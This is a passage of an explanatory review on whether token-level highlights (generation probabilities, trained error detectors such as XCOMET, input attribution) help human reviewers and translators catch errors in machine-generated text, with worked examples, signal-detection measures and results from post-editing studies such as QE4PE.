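# Do token-level explanations help human reviewers catch errors in generated text?

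## What token-level explanations show, and how their effect is measured

A token-level explanation marks individual words in a language model's output to show something about how the model produced them or how far to rely on them. A token is the unit of text that the model processes and generates, and can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. The marks are usually coloured backgrounds or underlining, and sometimes links from a word to a passage in a source. Researchers have tried them with translators, programmers, students and people looking up medical facts, mostly in the hope that people checking machine-written text will look harder at the places where it is likely to be wrong.

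Token-level explanations may not help reviewers catch errors. A mark can direct a reader to an error, but it can also reassure the reader about unmarked text, in which case people accept more text, with more confidence, without catching more mistakes. The answer also matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, because some designs have people judge AI work by reading explanations of it. Written explanations and evidence displays (source passages shown without the AI's verdict) are the natural comparison, since they are meant to help the same reader without marking words.

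Suppose a user gives a model a short encyclopaedia entry on Connecticut and asks for a one-sentence summary. The model writes, "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven, a port on Long Island Sound." New Haven is a port, but the capital is Hartford. A reviewer has to accept, reject or repair the sentence, and nothing in its wording reveals the error. An ideal display would mark "New Haven" but not "port". Designers can build a display from three different quantities: the model's own generation probabilities, the output of a trained error detector, and attribution to the input.

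### Generation probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, chooses one and adds it to the text. The generation probability is the probability the model gave to the token it chose. Because the model already computes this number while generating the text, showing it takes little extra work.

Readers see words, but a model may write one word as several tokens. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) presents a display for answers to medical questions that combines the token probabilities into one uncertainty score per word. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, converts the average back into a probability and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if a word's three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their natural logarithms would be −0.105, −0.693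 and −0.223, with an average of −0.341. Raising e to that power gives 0.71, so the word's uncertainty would be 0.29. The display gives more uncertain words a darker red background, and readers can move a threshold so that only words above it stay coloured.

Averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them can change whether a word is highlighted. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.36, the chance of the model writing exactly those three tokens in a row, so the uncertainty is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the word is red under multiplication and plain under averaging. Averaging keeps long words from looking doubtful just because they have many tokens, but it also gives a single improbable token less influence.

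A bigger difficulty is that a low probability shows only that the model also gave probability to other tokens. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) distinguish uncertainty about which claim to make next, how to word it, and which fact to state. Only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the claim is true. As an invented example, suppose that after "New Haven, a" the model gives 0.3 to "port", 0.3 to "seaport", 0.1 to "suburb", and the remaining 0.3 to words such as "historic" that begin a different claim. A display of raw token uncertainty would color "port" deep red, at 0.70, although the word is correct and "seaport" means the same thing.

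The paper's remedy, claim-conditioned probability, uses a second model to compare each alternative with what the first model wrote. The method divides the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning by the total probability of those that either keep or contradict it, ignoring the rest. For "port", this is 0.6 divided by 0.7, or 0.86, so the uncertainty drops to 0.14. In the paper's example, a generated biography of Madonna, this method marks a wrong count of Grammy awards, while the plain probability marks a correct claim.

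Regrouping alternatives doesn't help when the model gives the wrong word a high probability. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that every token can be likely given the tokens before it while the claim as a whole is false. Once the model has written "New", for example, "Haven" is very likely to follow, so any uncertainty about the name can only show on "New". If "New" was also likely, nothing in the sentence is flagged.

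Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how often models give wrong answers with high certainty. They collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, put them in a slightly different setting (a child asking for help with a school project, for instance), and kept the cases where the model now got them wrong. Between 10 and 40% of these wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Many right answers fell below it. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but the larger version of one of them made its errors with at least as much certainty as the smaller. Tuning to follow instructions increased the certainty of errors. About a fifth of the plain Mistral model's errors had a certainty of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned version's had 0.9 or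 more.

Simhi and colleagues left out errors where the model had learned a wrong fact. Those errors are probably even harder to mark, because they usually come with low uncertainty, according to *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025). For example, if a model had firmly learned in training that New Haven is the capital of Connecticut, the reviewer would see nothing marked.

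### Trained error detectors

Another approach is to train a model on examples of errors and have it predict which spans of a new output are wrong. These marks are called error highlights. The practice is oldest in machine translation, where it is called word-level quality estimation. There, the model predicts which words of a translation are wrong without a correct translation to compare them with.

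Such detectors outperform raw probabilities on some measures but still miss many errors. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared XCOMET, a widely used detector trained on human error annotations, with measures taken from the translation model itself. On English-to-Italian text, 51 to 60% of the words XCOMET marked were words a human editor had changed, depending on the version, compared with 34% for the translation model's best measure at its best setting. But XCOMET marked only 26 to 32% of the words the editor had changed. A reviewer who assumed unmarked text had been checked would miss about seven in ten changed words, a risk Sarti and colleagues also note. They got a better balance between false marks and missed errors by replacing the detector's default yes-or-no labels with its underlying probabilities, which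 let a designer choose how many false marks to accept for each extra error found.

Detectors can also use the internal states of the model that wrote the text, meaning the numbers its layers compute as it writes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained small classifiers on these states and found the clearest signal at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in their example about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions for one Mistral model, a classifier reading those tokens scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. The best probability-based method scored 0.75. On tasks that required a different skill from the one it was trained on, the classifier did no better than the probabilities, and sometimes worse, so a detector trained on trivia is probably a poor choice for reviewing code.

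People can also disagree about what counts as an error. "New Haven" is plainly wrong, but a clumsy phrase in a translation may or may not be an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators marking error spans in the same translations agreed with one another at an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical marks. A detector's measured quality therefore depends partly on whose marks it is scored against.

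### Attribution to the input

An attribution display links parts of an output to the parts of the input that support or cause them. Here it might connect "New Haven" to a sentence in the encyclopaedia entry.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a piece of the input as influential if removing it substantially changes what the model generates. Influence is measured by how much the logarithm of the output's probability falls. If the model gave "New Haven" a probability of 0.6 with the full entry and 0.06 without the sentence about the harbour, the fall is ln(0.6/0.06), or about 2.3, and that sentence gets a high score.

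Measuring this directly requires running the model again for every removal. *ContextCite* (2024) reduces the number of runs by removing random sets of sentences and fitting a weighted sum that predicts the answer's probability from the sentences that remain. The weights serve as influence scores. One of its examples needs 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Gradient methods instead calculate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each input token. This approximates the same influence without removing anything, but takes extra computation and memory.

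Attention weights take less computation to obtain because the model already produces them when it runs. They determine how much a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Averaging the weights gives accurate attributions for some models but very inaccurate ones for others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues correct this by using removal tests to learn how much to count each attention head, one of the separate units that compute the weights.

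How much such a heat map explains depends on the task. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why small models had preferred a wrong token to a right one, using a related technique that passes the model's final score back through its layers. For instruction-following, coding and agent tasks, the map over the input showed a recognisable cause in most cases, typically a relevant word that had received too little weight. A substantial share of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. The study covered only the simpler failures, the 17 to 41% in which replacing a single token was enough to correct the model's output.

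The easiest links to produce are citations that the model writes itself, but they may not reflect how it produced the answer. A model can answer from its training and then attach any passage that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct even if the document played no part in the answer, and the reader cannot tell whether it did. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful in this sense on questions based on Wikipedia.

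### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible when people find it convincing. This distinction underlies the result above and applies to every kind of explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other, and neither makes the output true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right.

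The Connecticut sentence shows how a reviewer can miss an error even when the explanation is faithful. A removal test might prove that "New Haven" came from the sentence about the harbour. The reviewer follows the link, finds a real encyclopaedia sentence containing New Haven and Connecticut, and moves on without checking whether it mentions the capital, which an influence score does not measure.

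Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical heat map that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because they would learn to reject answers that came with nonsensical maps. Since the map is unfaithful by design, better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers can test it only through proxies whose results vary with the task and the model. Whether a display helps people catch errors is a separate question, which researchers can answer by counting people's correct decisions.

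### Counting what reviewers catch

To count, researchers must know which outputs are wrong. They either use outputs whose correctness they can establish or insert planted errors on purpose. The main measures are then:

- The error detection rate, or hit rate: the share of wrong outputs (or of individual errors) that reviewers reject or fix. The rest are misses, wrong outputs that reviewers accept.
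- The false-alarm rate: the share of right outputs that reviewers reject. The rest are right outputs that reviewers accept, as they should.
- Overreliance: accepting wrong outputs, or following wrong advice, more often than one would without the aid. Measuring it takes a comparison with unaided reviewers.
- Time and confidence. Saved time is a gain only if detection holds up, and higher confidence is a loss if it attaches to wrong answers.

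Some studies report agreement, the share of cases in which the person's answer matches the model's. Agreement rises whether people accept more right outputs or more wrong ones. Plain accuracy has a similar weakness. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, without a display and then checks a comparable set with one.

| | Unaided | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
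| Right outputs rejected (false alarms) | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (errors caught, of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (errors missed) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 80% |

With the display, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but missed errors also rise from 8 to 12. The reviewer judges eight more of the right outputs correctly and four fewer of the wrong ones, and overall accuracy improves because right outputs are four times as common. Someone who accepted all 100 outputs without reading them would also score 80%. If half of the outputs had been wrong, the same rates of acceptance and rejection would have given 70% accuracy unaided and 65% with the display.

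Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, pulls the two effects apart. Its sensitivity measure, d′, expresses how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart, and its criterion, c, expresses response bias, the person's leaning toward one response whatever the case. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

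d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. When reviewers are looking for errors, a hit is a wrong output that they reject. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward accepting outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer leans toward rejecting them.

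The unaided reviewer has H = 12/20 = 0.60 and F = 16/80 = 0.20, which gives d′ = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 and c = 0.29. With the display, H = 0.40 and F = 0.10, so d′ = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 and c = 0.77. The reviewer is no better at telling errors from correct text (if anything, very slightly worse) and is much more willing to accept the text.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who oversee AI. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, later recorded the pattern in an experiment where AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required but not how accurate they were. The bias can also be toward rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations that came with accounts of how they had been checked, which varied in detail.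 The evidence against each error was always visible, and the models caught over 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of bias only if the reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs both follow normal curves with the same spread, which cannot be checked from accept-or-reject decisions alone. A reviewer who catches every error has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of wrong and right outputs, before calculating the rates. Small samples are a more common problem. In the example, the fall in detection is a difference of four decisions on 20 wrong outputs, which a single reviewer could produce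 by chance, so a study needs many reviewers or many wrong outputs before a change in H is good evidence of the display's effect.

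## Professional translators working with marked error spans

Much of a translator's work today is post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation by hand. Developers of word-level quality estimation hoped to make this work faster and safer by marking where post-editors should look. Translators can also judge these marks better than most people because they read both languages and can check each mark against the source.

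### How accurate the marks must be

Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, tried to find the accuracy at which marks start to help. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked words that really are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that carry a mark):

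F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a translated page contains 20 wrong words. A detector that marks 16 of them, along with four correct words, has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8. A detector that marks 100 words, including all 20 errors, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33.

The best detectors of the time scored 60 to 63%. Shenoy and colleagues simulated better ones to study their effect, by flipping some of the true labels. They flipped labels on nouns most often because a real detector made most of its mistakes there. Sixteen professional translators and one translation student then corrected 32 English–German segments from Wikipedia. The marks coloured every word red or green and came from a real detector at 63.5% or from simulated ones at 75, 85 and 95%.

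Average helpfulness ratings on a nine-point scale rose with the accuracy of the marks, from 1.5 to 3.25, 7 and 8. Participants worked faster at 85% and 95% accuracy than at the lower levels, and their translations came closer to a reference translation with each increase in accuracy. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that marks need an F1 of at least 80% to support post-editing.

The 80% threshold is uncertain because the researchers did not test marks at that level, only at one level above it and one below. They also did not test translators working without marks, so the experiment shows that good marks are better than bad ones, but not whether any marks are better than none. The quality measure also favoured accurate marks. It counted the edits separating each translation from a single reference, and the simulated marks pointed toward that same reference, so a translator who followed them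 would score well even if another wording was just as good. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this and call for human assessment.

The ratings also need some caution. In half of the conditions, the shade of red or green was meant to show how sure the detector was. Participants preferred the shading at the two higher accuracy levels, even though the researchers had picked the shades at those levels at random within each colour, so the shading added no information.

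Current detectors may fall well short of 80%. XCOMET's precision and recall on Italian, given earlier, imply an F1 of at most about 0.42, although scores from different texts are not strictly comparable. To show whether such marks help, a study would need to compare translators who see them with translators who see none.

### The design of QE4PE

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, made that comparison with 42 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half into Dutch. In each language, three translators produced corrections for the oracle highlights, twelve did the main task and six assessed the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by NLLB, an open translation model with 3.3 billion parameters.

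The 24 translators in the main task worked in one of four conditions:

- No highlights.
- Uncertainty highlights. The researchers ran the translation model ten times, switching off a different random part of its network each time (a technique called Monte Carlo dropout), and marked the words whose log-probability varied most between runs.
- Trained-detector highlights, from the largest version of XCOMET.
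- Oracle highlights. Spans that two of the three earlier translators had changed counted as minor errors, and spans that all three had changed counted as major ones.

The researchers set the uncertainty threshold so that it marked about as many words as XCOMET did. In a preliminary check, they measured how well each method ranked the words that the earlier translators had changed above the words they had left alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The dropout method scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for XCOMET and about 0.1 for plain generation probabilities. Individual translators scored only 0.53 and 0.55 against the consensus that their own edits had helped to form, so even the oracle highlights depend partly on which translators' edits were used.

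Before the main task, every translator corrected a few documents with XCOMET's highlights. The researchers used this to sort the translators by speed, then assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each condition in each language. All the translators edited the same 51 documents, about 6,800 words, without knowing where their highlights came from. With only three translators per condition in each language, one person's habits can shift the average considerably.

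### Separating real errors from edits the marks provoked

Highlights led Italian translators to edit more and Dutch translators to edit less. Italian translators without highlights changed 5% of the text, and those with highlights changed 12 to 16%. Dutch translators without highlights changed 14%, and those with highlights changed 9 to 11%.

A high rate of edits inside the highlights could mean that they marked real problems, or that translators felt obliged to change anything highlighted. To tell these apart, Sarti and colleagues used a method they call projection, laying the highlights from one condition over the edits of translators who had seen none. These translators could not have been reacting to the highlights, so if their edits still clustered in the same places, the highlights marked text that translators would change anyway.

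The table gives the share of characters that translators changed. The figures for unmarked text follow from the ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

| | Marked text, highlights shown | Same text, no highlights shown | Unmarked text, highlights shown | Same text, no highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, trained detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
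| Italian, oracle | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, oracle | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |

All the percentages are low partly because the method counts characters. A translator who turns the Italian *traduttore* into the feminine *traduttrice* has corrected the whole word but changed only its ending.

In Italian, translators who saw XCOMET's marks changed 28% of the marked text, while translators who saw no marks changed 14% of it, so about half of the editing inside the marks would probably have happened anyway. Translators working without highlights were 3.5 times as likely to change text that XCOMET had marked as text it had not, compared with 1.2 times for marks placed at random, so XCOMET's marks were in sensible places. But translators who saw highlights also changed more of the unmarked text,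 14% compared with 4%. The highlights seem to have made the Italian translators more willing to change text whether or not it was marked, a shift in response bias.

The Dutch results may be more worrying for reviewers. Translators with highlights changed marked text about as often as those without highlights, but they changed unmarked text less often, perhaps because the absence of a mark reassured them. Sarti and colleagues think the Dutch translators concentrated their edits on the highlights, and suggest that culture may explain the difference between the languages.

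Their breakdown by speed suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the apparent neglect of unmarked text in Dutch comes mostly from one heavy editor in the comparison group. Each speed group included one translator without highlights. Among the three Dutch translators without highlights, the average-speed one changed 32% of the social media text and 19% of the biomedical text, far more than the other two. The fast and slow ones edited about as much as the translators with highlights at their speed. The Italian increase is better supported because it appears at all three speeds.

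For both languages, projection also can't show whether the extra edits were needed. It shows which edits people would have made without prompting, so if the marks led a translator to an error that others had overlooked, it would count that correction as a provoked edit too. Telling needed edits from unnecessary ones requires assessing the finished translations.

### Speed and quality in QE4PE

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Speed varied much more between individuals, and those who were fast in the first task stayed fast regardless of highlighting. Dutch translators exceeded 300 characters a minute almost only when they had either no highlights or oracle highlights, which Sarti and colleagues take as a sign that less accurate highlights slow people down.

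Sarti and colleagues also modelled the time spent editing each segment. Longer segments took more time, as did segments with a larger share of highlighted text. They write that highlights increased the Italian translators' speed, but their model predicts editing time, and its positive coefficients for Italian with highlights suggest slower work if taken at face value.

The effect of highlights on editing speed varied with subject matter. After the main task, every translator edited a few more documents without highlights, so the researchers could compare each person's speed with and without them. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators have to check terminology when a medical term is marked, but can quickly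 fix an awkward phrase in a post. The comparison is rough because the documents without highlights were different ones and contained only 50 segments, compared with 325 in the main task.

To measure quality, six other translators in each language assessed 148 segments in every version, marking the remaining errors and giving each segment a score from 0 to 100. The scores hardly separated the conditions. Most post-edited segments had improved nearly as much as they could, with or without highlights. The error counts, averaged over the three translators in each condition, vary more:

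| | Italian, all errors | Italian, major errors | Dutch, all errors | Dutch, major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 150 | 55 | 134 | 39 |
| No highlights | 98 | 19 | 101 | 24 |
| Uncertainty | 119 | 42 | 84 | 18 |
| Trained detector | 99 | 28 | 134 | 30 |
| Oracle | 44 | 6 | 120 | 32 |

The published article's summary and the preprint's detailed breakdown by error type have the major and minor counts swapped. The table uses the preprint's version, and the totals are the same in both.

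In Italian, translations edited with oracle highlights had fewer than half as many remaining errors as those edited without highlights, but in Dutch they had more. The uncertainty method did worst in Italian and best in Dutch. The machine made a similar number of errors in both languages, so an effect of the highlights themselves should not reverse like this. Much of the variation probably reflects which translators were in each group.

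In the Italian data, the two groups of translators who saw automatic highlights changed more than twice as much text as the group who saw none, but they left 99 and 119 errors, compared with 98. Most of their extra edits evidently did not remove anything the assessors considered an error. The oracle group edited slightly less than these two groups and left far fewer errors. Accurate highlights may explain that difference, although the Dutch result is a reason not to count on this effect.

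### The thirteen planted errors

An average over whole documents can hide a few serious mistakes, so the researchers inserted 13 critical errors, the same ones in both languages, before producing the highlights. For example, they removed "no" from a statement that a medical study had found no significant differences, and they changed numbers, acronyms and the name of an enzyme.

Translators without highlights edited 44% of the planted errors. Those with uncertainty or trained-detector highlights edited 60%, and those with oracle highlights 63%. The paper gives the improvement as 16 to 20%, but the detailed results in the preprint by Sarti and colleagues show gaps of 16 to 19 percentage points. Translators with highlights therefore edited about 40% more of the planted errors than those without.

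This is the best evidence in QE4PE that highlights help people catch mistakes, and the results for individual errors support it. XCOMET marked six of the planted errors in both languages. On average, translators without highlights edited 61% of these, and translators who saw XCOMET's marks edited 78%. For the three errors that XCOMET missed in both languages, the figures were 39% without highlights and 36% with them. Editing increased for the marked errors but not for the missed ones, as one would expect if the marks caused the increase.

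One of those three missed errors was text added to the translation with no basis in the source. XCOMET's highlights left it unmarked. All six translators without highlights dealt with the addition, but only three of the six who worked with XCOMET's highlights did. Groups of six are too small to establish a pattern, but the result fits the worry that reviewers treat unmarked text as checked.

The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators still left 40% of them unchanged. The missing "no" was among the hardest to catch. Half of the translators without highlights restored it or otherwise changed the sentence, compared with only a third of those with uncertainty highlights. Most of the uncertainty highlights covered text that translators saw no need to change, so they had good reason to pass over some of them quickly.

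The oracle highlights covered about 65% of the planted critical errors, because a span was marked only if at least two of the three earlier translators had changed it. About a third of the errors therefore went uncorrected by at least two of these professionals, who were working in their usual software without time measurements. Highlights based on human corrections omit errors that the translators missed, so they are an imperfect guide to what an ideal detector could achieve.

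The study measured how often translators caught the planted errors, but not how often they changed text that was already right. Italian translators made far more edits of every kind when they had highlights, so they could have caught more planted errors just by changing more words. The published rates combine Italian and Dutch, so they do not show whether the gain was as large in Dutch, where most translators edited no more with highlights than without.

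### Adding suggested corrections

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, ran a smaller experiment that deals with some of these problems. Eight professional translators, most with more than ten years of experience, each corrected eight English–Dutch texts of about 200 words. Half of the texts were news and half were biomedical abstracts from the QE4PE collection. Every translator worked in all four conditions, with two texts in each, and the researchers rotated the texts so that differences between people and between texts would largely cancel out.

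In one condition translators saw no highlights, and in another they saw the errors XCOMET had marked. The researchers had noticed that XCOMET sometimes marked single letters or fragments of words, which gave a translator little idea of what was supposed to be wrong. For the remaining two conditions, they passed XCOMET's marks to xTower, a language model trained to explain and correct translation errors, and had it rewrite the translation. They compared the two versions and highlighted whatever xTower had changed. In one of these conditions, translators saw only the highlights. In the other, they could also hover over a highlight to see the proposed correction and click to accept it.

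Average speed and quality were nearly the same in all four conditions, with quality scored by one experienced translator. But individual translators differed: one was much faster with xTower's highlights and suggestions, while another was much slower with its highlights but produced better translations. With only eight translators, the study could easily have missed a modest average effect, so it is stronger evidence against a large gain in speed than against a small one.

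The researchers had also planted two critical errors in each text, each of them a changed negation, a serious mistranslation or a serious omission. The results for these errors did differ between conditions.

| | Planted errors fixed | Number out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.5% | 20 |
| XCOMET highlights | 90.6% | 29 |
| xTower highlights | 90.6% | 29 |
| xTower highlights with suggestions | 84.4% | 27 |

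The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages, because its printed counts do not match them. van Tellingen and colleagues give 80, 125, 125 and 121 errors fixed out of 128 in each condition, but 125 out of 128 is 97.7%, not the reported 90.6%. Each condition had only 32 chances to fix an error (eight translators, two texts each, two errors per text), and 128 is the total for all four conditions. The percentages are consistent with 32 chances per condition. They also fit the paper's separate figures for news and biomedical texts, in which translators fixed 79% and 83% of the planted errors overall, whereas the printed counts would imply 88%.

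The text reports that translators missed seven of the 32 errors when they had suggestions, which would be a catch rate of 78.1%, but the reported rate of 84.4% means they missed five. Either way, they caught fewer errors with suggestions than with highlights alone, though the difference of two or four errors is small enough to be chance.

The difference between 20 and 29 errors fixed is harder to dismiss. A Fisher exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, although it treats all 64 decisions as independent even though each translator made several of them. Keystroke counts were similar in all conditions, which suggests that the gain came from the highlights directing translators' effort to the serious errors rather than from heavier editing. This is closer to a real improvement in telling correct text from errors than anything QE4PE could show for Italian.

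But these results describe a best case, because every planted error had a highlight, which no existing detector could guarantee. XCOMET detected only 11 of the 16 planted errors, and xTower's corrections touched only 10. To test whether a mark helps people notice an error, the researchers marked the missed ones by hand. They labeled these "major error", which the interface showed in orange. All of xTower's own highlights were yellow, so the hand-made ones may have been the only orange marks in that condition and would have stood out.

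If translators fix 90.6% of marked errors and 62.5% of unmarked ones, and a detector marks 11 of 16 errors, as XCOMET did, they would fix roughly 82% overall. That is a gain of 19 percentage points, compared with 28 if every error were marked. It happens to be close to the gain in QE4PE, where the errors XCOMET missed stayed unmarked. This estimate assumes that translators check unmarked text as carefully as they would without highlights. If they grow complacent, the gain would be smaller.

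Translators fixed more of the serious errors, but their translations were no better on average. This may be because each 200-word text contained only two planted errors, while the quality scores covered everything else too, including style. The planted errors are the more relevant measure if a reviewer's main job is to catch a wrong dosage or negation. Speed and overall quality, which did not improve, matter more to a publisher who wants readable text sooner.

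### What translators thought of the marks

Most translators in QE4PE did not think the highlights had made them faster or improved their work. Most also said the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Both of these claims are hard to reconcile with the finding that translators edited more of the planted errors when they had highlights, and the claim about editing is also hard to reconcile with the Italian edit rates. One translator called the highlights "more of an eye distraction" because they often marked correct text. Some had noticed unmarked errors and sensibly decided to ignore the highlights and check every sentence.

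Translators who saw the more accurate oracle highlights rated them about the same as the automatic ones, and only one said that they had made editing faster and easier. Sarti and colleagues conclude that improving the detectors may not be enough to make translators find highlights useful.

The translators interviewed by van Tellingen and colleagues had similar doubts. Five of the eight felt highlights made no difference to whether they spotted errors, although highlights were associated with the largest improvement in the study. Three thought the highlights had slowed them down, mainly because they had to deal with wrong ones, and only two thought they had worked faster. A couple did like having the highlights as a safety net.

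The translators viewed the suggested corrections much more favorably. Seven of the eight said the suggestions helped them detect errors, seven thought the suggestions improved their translations, and six believed they had worked faster. However, measured speed and quality did not improve, and they fixed no more planted errors than with plain highlights. On average, they accepted about half of the suggestions, with individual rates from 27% to 77%.

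The translators were also unreliable judges of which highlights were accurate. Without knowing which system had produced them, they rated xTower's highlights as more accurate than XCOMET's, at 3.50 against 2.75 on a five-point scale. But XCOMET's highlights more closely matched the edits of translators who had worked without highlights. xTower had done better in an earlier check on QE4PE texts, so which set is more accurate may depend on the texts. xTower's highlights did cover changes that a reader could make sense of. The ratings again show that highlights can seem plausible without being more accurate, even to professional translators.

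One likely reason translators' opinions of highlights differ from the measured effects is that the drawbacks are easier to notice than the benefits. Checking and dismissing a false mark takes a moment and is annoying. When a mark leads to a real error, the translator fixes it but can't tell whether they would have caught it without the mark, because that requires a comparison with people who saw no mark.

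Van Tellingen and colleagues also found that translators tended to treat a mistaken highlight as an optional rewording when it came with a suggested correction, and as a distraction when it did not. Five of the eight translators said that suggestions made them more confident in their choices, compared with three for highlights alone. But they had fixed at least as many of the planted errors without the suggestions, so the added confidence did not reflect better checking.

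## People who cannot read the translation they are judging

Unlike professional translators, most people who use machine translation know only one of the two languages, so they have to decide whether to trust text they cannot compare with the original.

People who know only one of the two languages judge translations badly without help. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues gave 452 visitors to a language museum short Spanish messages with English translations, and asked which of two pictures each message described. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate faulty translations as worse than correct ones, even when the English was odd ("Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase"). They chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading, but their confidence did not fall measurably. Some visitors compared the two texts after losing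 points, but this did not help unless they knew Spanish well.

### Four aids for the same decision

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four ways of helping such readers. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant judged 20 translated sentences as either safe to share or in need of review by a bilingual, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They judged each sentence first without help and then again with one of these aids:

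- Error highlights. XCOMET, the detector from the translators' studies, marked words in the Spanish text, with colours for minor, major and critical errors. If it found nothing, a message said so.
- A written explanation. Llama-3 70B, an open language model, assessed the translation in one or two sentences.
- A backtranslation. Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- A question table. It listed questions about the English text, with one answer drawn from the original and another from the backtranslation.

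Highlights and explanations show the reader a judgment of the translation, while backtranslations and question tables mostly give the reader English material to compare.

The researchers recruited 73 people and excluded one who failed the attention checks, which left 18 for each aid. Five bilingual annotators had judged the translations beforehand, and the researchers chose ten that most annotators considered safe and ten that most did not. Nine of the ten unsafe translations contained a planted error that changed, removed or added meaning.

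The question tables use a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) developed for this kind of reader in *AskQE*. A language model breaks the source sentence into simple facts, and a second model discards any that the sentence does not support. Another model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers them twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation. For example, if the English mentions mild symptoms and the Spanish mentions severe ones, the table might include a question about what kind of symptoms people have, with the answers "mild" and "severe" side by side. Matching answers appear in orange and differing ones in blue, so the colours are also a kind of automatic mark, but on words the reader understands.

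In a simulation on biomedical translations with naturally occurring errors, a rule compared the answers to accept or reject each translation, and its decisions agreed with professional annotators 76% of the time. The best figure for XCOMET was 64%. The method has trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". It can also miss an error that no question covers, and the tables in the user study averaged fewer than three questions per sentence.

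The table below shows participants' decisions before and after they saw each aid. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of changed decisions and differ by up to two percentage points from averages elsewhere in the paper.

| | Correct decisions | Bad translations rejected | Good translations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% → 65% | 47% → 54% | 73% → 75% |
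| Written explanation | 63% → 69% | 53% → 68% | 73% → 69% |
| Backtranslation | 60% → 72% | 51% → 62% | 69% → 81% |
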